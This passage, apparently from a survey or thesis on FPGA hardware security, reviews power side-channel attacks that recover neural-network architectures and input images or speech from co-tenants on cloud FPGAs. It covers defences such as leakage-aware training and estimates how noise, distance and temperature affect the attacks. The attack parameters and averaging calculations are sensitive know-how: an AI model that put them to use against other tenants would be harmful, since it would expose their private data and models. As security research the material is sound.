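The researchers suggest that the version made only of lookup tables leaks less because it may use less power. The evidence for this is weak. Each percentage comes from about 1,000 test images, so it has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the other three versions do not clearly differ. A picture of the set-up also shows the probe in a different position for the lookup-table-only version, which could explain its lower result.

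### Knowing which circuit the victim runs

Liu and colleagues' classifiers failed on versions of the victim with different memory or arithmetic units, but Huegle and colleagues' generator still worked on a recompiled victim running on a second PYNQ-Z1 board. One reason may be that recompiling does not change which kinds of units do the computation. The type of measurement may also matter, because a magnetic probe is more sensitive to where current flows than a sensor that measures the shared power supply.

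Etim and colleagues list three ways for an attacker to learn the microarchitecture. The victim may use a public design or a common tool, or the attacker may reverse-engineer the circuit or study its power traces over many runs. As an example of reverse engineering, they cite an attack by Gongye and colleagues that revealed the data flow and scheduling of an encrypted commercial accelerator. But that attack used electromagnetic measurements, which a remote tenant cannot make.

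A common tool helps only if the attacker can find the settings the victim used. The folding attacks identify some of these settings with an on-chip sensor, but only among versions the attacker has already built. If a victim could choose among four foldings, two precisions and four combinations of memory and arithmetic units, the attacker would have 32 versions to profile. If each version needed its own reconstruction model trained on 60,000 images, the attacker would have to record 1.92 million traces. Identifying the version first would avoid most of this work, because the attacker would then train only one model. Etim and colleagues have not measured how much worse their attack performs when the attacker is slightly wrong about the design.

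### Training a network to leak less

Changing the circuit can require much more hardware. Masking, for instance, splits each secret value into random parts and computes on them separately, so that no single part reveals the value. Meyers cites a design that masks a whole neural network but needs almost six times the resources of the unprotected one. Pixel substitution requires little hardware but sharply reduced the accuracy of most victim networks. Meyers also describes retraining the victim's network so that its power use depends less on the input.

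Ordinary training adjusts weights by calculating how a small change in each one affects the error. This method can't be applied directly to leakage because no formula connects the weights to the voltage readings. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the trace that a given image and set of weights would produce on the FPGA. They then retrained the victim to classify images correctly while keeping the predicted trace the same for every image.

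They tested this with the Power2Picture attack on handwritten digits and a ZCU104 board. To change the weights without recompiling the circuit, they switched FINN from weights built into the circuit to weights that stream in from separate memory. The table shows how many recovered digits a classifier recognized:

| Victim | Recovered digits recognized | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in weights | 65.75% | 0.56 |
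| Streamed weights | 38.70% | 0.34 |
| Streamed weights and leakage-aware training | 22.07% | 0.25 |

The thesis reports a 66.4% reduction, which compares the last row with the first and so includes the effect of streaming. Training alone reduced the success rate from 38.70% to 22.07%, the 43% reduction that Meyers gives in the discussion. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so training removed about 58% of the attacker's remaining advantage over guessing. The victim's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the defence needs no extra hardware or time during inference.

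The protection may be weaker against a better attack. Reibold and colleagues used a more sensitive type of sensor and a different reconstruction network to recover recognizable versions of most spoken words from an accelerator with streamed weights on the same type of board. Meyers does not say whether the attacker retrained the generator on traces from the protected network, as an attacker who knew about the defence would. The surrogate was also trained on data from only one type of board and sensor, so the defence may hide the leak less well from other sensors.

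Training can also increase leakage. In another experiment, Meyers and co-authors trained networks to use power in a distinct pattern for each output category, so that an attacker could recover the network's output from the traces. Across six combinations of network and data set, this lowered classification accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and in one case not at all, so a victim who downloads such a network might not notice the change. The attacker would have to supply the network, but would no longer have to rely on the leakage of an ordinary one.

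## Noise from other tenants, distance and operating conditions

An FPGA with room for two tenants may well have room for three or four, and each extra tenant would disturb the voltage that the attacker measures. Etim and colleagues write that none of the three closely related studies (Huegle and colleagues' image attack and the two papers by Moini and colleagues) tested an attack with further tenants on the chip. When Tian and colleagues attacked three accelerators on Amazon's F1 service, they too ran each one alone with the sensor. The folding and speech experiments that Meyers describes also had only the victim, the sensors and some control logic on the chip.

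In two experiments, the extra activity came from the victim itself. Zhang and colleagues could separate the layers almost as well when the victim ran five image classifications at once. Streaming the weights from separate memory degraded Power2Picture's image recovery much more. These results suggest that competing activity harms image recovery more than architecture recovery. However, neither test is good evidence of how another tenant's circuit would affect the attacks, because that circuit would start and stop independently of the victim.

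Etim and colleagues expect that how much noise from other tenants weakens their attack will depend on the chip's power supply, how heavily those tenants compute and where their circuits are. As a first step, they propose repeating the attack while the rest of the victim's network, or some unrelated logic, runs beside the one filter they tested.

### Distance between victim and sensor

Moini and colleagues measured the effect of distance by moving the accelerator and leaving the sensor where it was. On the ZCU104, they moved it to the opposite side of the chip. The larger chip on Amazon's F1 service consists of three separate pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. There, the accelerator and the sensor started on the same die, and the researchers then moved the accelerator to the next one. The table gives the similarity between the original and recovered digit, measured as normalized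 cross-correlation:

| Platform | Adjacent, before denoising | Far apart, before denoising | Adjacent, denoised | Far apart, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | 0.745 | 0.594 | 0.791 | 0.655 |
| VCU118 | 0.678 | 0.646 | 0.738 | 0.697 |
| Amazon F1 | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.716 | 0.547 |

The researchers still considered the digit recognizable on the two local boards. With the accelerator far from the sensor, 3,000 runs on the ZCU104 gave a score of 0.594 before denoising, slightly less than the 0.61 from 500 runs with the accelerator next to the sensor. The attack therefore needed about six times as many runs when the accelerator was far away. If the noise stayed the same, the signal must have shrunk by a factor of about √6, or 2.4.

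The drop was much smaller on the VCU118, which has the same model of chip as Amazon's F1, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the drop on F1. Moving the accelerator on F1 also put it on a die that holds part of Amazon's shell, which uses a lot of power. Moini and colleagues think the shell had a modest influence, but they changed the distance and the surroundings together, so the size of that influence is unknown.

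An attacker may not be able to choose a good position. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between clouds where tenants can place their logic anywhere and clouds where the provider confines each tenant to one region. In the second kind, the attacker's nearest neighbour might be a third tenant, whose activity would reach the sensor at full strength while the victim's arrived weakened.

Distance can matter far more between chips than within one. In the encryption experiments that Zeitouni and colleagues reviewed, recovering a key took 500 times as many encryptions when the attacker and victim were on separate chips on the same board as when they shared a chip. This comparison only partly applies to neural networks. A network's architecture, like an encryption key, stays the same while the attacker collects millions of traces, but an input image may appear only once.

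### Steady and varying loads

Extra activity on the chip does not always hurt the attacker. Moini and colleagues cite a finding by Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer that small voltage changes are easier to detect while the chip draws a lot of steady power. To test this, Moini's team added 50,000 ring oscillators to the VCU118, in 50 groups of 1,000, placed away from the victim and the sensor to limit the effect of their heat. The recovered digits looked better with the oscillators running.

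The oscillators only consume power, and together they draw a nearly constant current. This lowers every sensor reading by about the same amount, and the attacker's filter removes any constant offset. The remaining effect can help the attacker, probably because logic slows more for each millivolt of drop when its supply voltage is already low.

Unlike the oscillators, another tenant's neural network would draw a current that changed from cycle to cycle with its data, and over longer periods as it moved between layers or waited for memory. The improvement with 50,000 oscillators is therefore no evidence that the attack would still work alongside another tenant's accelerator of 50,000 logic cells.

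A varying load's effect on the attack depends on how fast it changes. Suppose another tenant starts a heavy calculation that lowers the sensor reading by three stages and keeps it there. The digit attack subtracts the mean of the previous ten readings, so the filtered value is 3.0 in the first cycle, 2.7 in the second and 0.3 in the tenth. If the drop came at the same point in every run, an attacker using a threshold of 0.5 would mark nine background pixels as part of the digit. If it came once per run at a random point, averaging the runs would spread it into a gradual slope over the 784 cycles, and the filter would leave only about 0.02 of a stage.

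Slow changes are fairly harmless to the digit attack, but fast changes pass through its filter. An attack on the architecture is more vulnerable to slow changes. Fast noise partly cancels out over the thousands of cycles in a layer, whereas another tenant's layers can last as long as the victim's and produce similar rises and falls. A pause between two of the victim's layers might disappear from the trace if another tenant was computing then.

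The shell adds its own varying load, as Tian and colleagues' recordings of the systolic array showed during data transfers. On a shared chip, data transfers for any tenant could cause large voltage drops while the victim was computing. The digit attack on F1 faced less of this problem because no other customer was sending data through the shell.

### How much averaging can compensate

Nobody has measured how many extra runs another tenant would cost the digit attack, but it is possible to calculate this for random noise that is independent from run to run. Let σ_s be the standard deviation of the noise in one reading when only the victim and the sensor are active, and σ_c the standard deviation of the noise that other tenants add. Independent variances add up, and averaging N runs divides their sum by N:

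variance of the average = (σ_s² + σ_c²) / N

To get the same precision as N runs on a quiet chip, the attacker needs

N′ = N · (1 + σ_c²/σ_s²)

runs. If the other tenants' noise has three times the amplitude of the existing noise, the factor is 1 + 3² = 10. The 200 runs after which the digit became recognizable on the ZCU104 would then become 2,000. The table applies the formula to those 200 runs and to the 3,000 runs behind the better pictures, for a victim that processes 30 images per second:

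| Tenant noise divided by existing noise (σ_c/σ_s) | Runs instead of 200 | Time | Runs instead of 3,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 8 seconds | 3,750 | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 400 | 13 seconds | 6,000 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 2,000 | 67 seconds | 30,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 20,200 | 11 minutes | 303,000 | 2.8 hours |

These values are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the victim's signal stays equally strong. If the victim were far from the sensor, as in the ZCU104 test, the 2,000 runs would become about 12,000.

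The results from Amazon's service give a rough idea of where a real chip might fall in the table. Before denoising, 6,000 runs on F1 gave almost the same score as 3,000 on the VCU118. If noise explains the whole difference, Amazon's environment added about as much noise as was already there, which corresponds to the second row. But the F1 accelerator also ran at a higher clock frequency, which may account for part of the difference, and a busy tenant would probably add more noise than an idle shell.

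A tenfold increase in the number of runs is less of an obstacle to recovering the architecture than to recovering inputs. Recording all of ResNet-18 on the VTA would take 153,500 runs instead of 15,350, which a popular image service could still supply. To recover an input, the attacker would need the scene in front of the camera to stay still for ten times as long.

### When averaging fails

Averaging removes only noise that changes randomly between runs. If another tenant's activity keeps the same timing relative to the victim's, part of its noise repeats in every run and stays in the average. This could happen if one event, such as the arrival of a camera frame, started both circuits. Even a small repeating part limits how much averaging can help. Suppose the tenant's noise again has three times the amplitude of the existing noise, and 1% of its variance repeats exactly. An unlimited number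 of runs would give a picture no better than about 11 runs on a quiet chip, unless the filter removed the repeating part.

An attacker could reduce repeating noise from another tenant by recording the victim while it processed many different images. The average of those traces would keep the repeating pattern but not the details of any one image, so the attacker could subtract that average from a trace. This would work only while the other tenant kept the same schedule and its activity did not depend on the victim's image.

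Another tenant can also disrupt the timing that averaging depends on. Tian and colleagues' trigger reacts when a reading falls four standard deviations below the mean, so on a busy chip another tenant's data transfer could set it off. If half of the recordings started at the wrong time, the victim's signal in the average would be half as strong, and the attacker would need at least four times as many recordings. Tian and colleagues also save memory by storing only low readings, but a tenant with a heavy, constant load could push nearly every reading below the threshold.

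A large enough disturbance could also saturate the sensor. In the earlier example of a TDC with a 50 MHz clock, the logic would have to slow down by about 19% before the signal no longer reached the delay chain and the reading stuck at zero. Ordinary activity should rarely slow it that much. Routing delay sensors are probably more vulnerable, because a modest voltage shift could make all their signals arrive before the sensor takes its reading, or all arrive after. An attacker can recalibrate after a lasting shift, but not if the load changes during a run.

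Some attacks cannot average over repeated runs. The generators for digits and speech can work from one trace, but noise already limits the speech attack on the ZCU104, where averaging ten traces clearly helped. If another tenant added noise with three times the amplitude of the existing noise, an average of ten traces would be about as noisy as one trace on a quiet chip. A single trace would have ten times the noise variance, and no experiment shows how well a generator would work at that level.

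Averaging several sensors reduces the error that each one adds, but it does not remove the other tenant's voltage changes, which all of them pick up. Sensors in different places might help to tell two tenants apart, since each tenant affects nearby sensors most. Meyers found a small benefit from using several positions even without another tenant. Accuracy in inferring neuron counts from folded layers rose from 82% with the best single sensor to 85% with all five.

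Meyers suggests training attack models on traces from varied conditions to make the models more resistant to noise. An attacker could run other circuits beside the copy of the victim during profiling, but would have to guess what the real co-tenants were doing.

### Temperature

Temperature affects the speed of the logic and therefore the sensor readings. It hardly changes during a single run, so it acts more like a constant offset than noise from another tenant.

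Meyers and co-authors trained their folding classifier on traces from one board in an office at 18 to 25 °C, then tested it on a second board in a climate chamber at 0, 40 and 70 °C. The lowest accuracy was 93%, for the network with 20 neurons per layer, compared with 100% at room temperature. The convolutional network's accuracy stayed at 99%. Power2Picture was similarly robust on the PYNQ-Z1.

Temperature had more effect in the experiments where Meyers and co-authors tried to read a network's output category from its power use. They used two ZCU104 boards and compared ordinary networks with networks that they had trained to leak the category. The table shows how often a classifier recovered the right category for handwritten digits from networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer:

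| Network | Temperature | 10 runs averaged | 100 runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Room | 56% | 62% |
| Ordinary | 0 °C | 59% | 62% |
| Ordinary | 40 °C | 55% | 63% |
| Trained to leak | Room | 89% | 96% |
| Trained to leak | 0 °C | 84% | 93% |
| Trained to leak | 40 °C | 78% | 93% |

For the network trained to leak, the classifier's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower at 40 °C than at room temperature with ten runs, but only three points lower with 100. Averaging more runs reduces noise but cannot remove a shift that is the same in every run, so most of the loss at 40 °C probably came from noise. The classifier was trained on traces from both boards and all three temperatures, which would have helped it handle constant shifts. An attacker who had profiled only at room temperature might do worse.

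The table also allows a rough estimate of how another tenant would affect the attack. If a tenant added three times the existing noise, 100 runs would be about as precise as ten runs are now. At room temperature, the attacker's accuracy would fall from 96% to about 89% for the network trained to leak and from 62% to about 56% for the ordinary one, if the classifier had been trained on equally noisy traces. Accuracy for the ordinary network would fall little because the main problem there is that traces for different digits overlap, which leaves many of them ambiguous even when measured very precisely.

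### Differences between boards

Differences between boards are also the same in every run, so an attacker cannot average them away. The folding classifier still worked almost perfectly on a second board, but the classifiers for neuron counts needed more statistics to handle the change. Power2Picture was much less accurate on a second ZCU104, although recompiling the design may have contributed to the drop.

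A method for identifying pirated networks was more reliable across operating conditions. Meyers and co-authors generated inputs that should cause unusually high or low power use in one network, then checked how many had the expected effect. They tested five networks from each of two architectures, on one board at room temperature and on another at 0, 20 and 45 °C. At least 91% of the inputs always had the expected effect on the correct network, compared with at most 70% on the wrong ones, so a threshold of 90% identified every network without a false match. The method is less useful to a spying tenant because it requires choosing the victim's inputs.

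None of these tests used more than two boards of the same type. Two boards can show that an attack depends on the individual chip, but they give little indication of how accuracy would vary across the thousands of chips in a data centre. The tests also changed the temperature or the board while the chip ran only the victim, the sensors and their control logic. In a cloud, another busy tenant would heat the chip and add noise at the same time.
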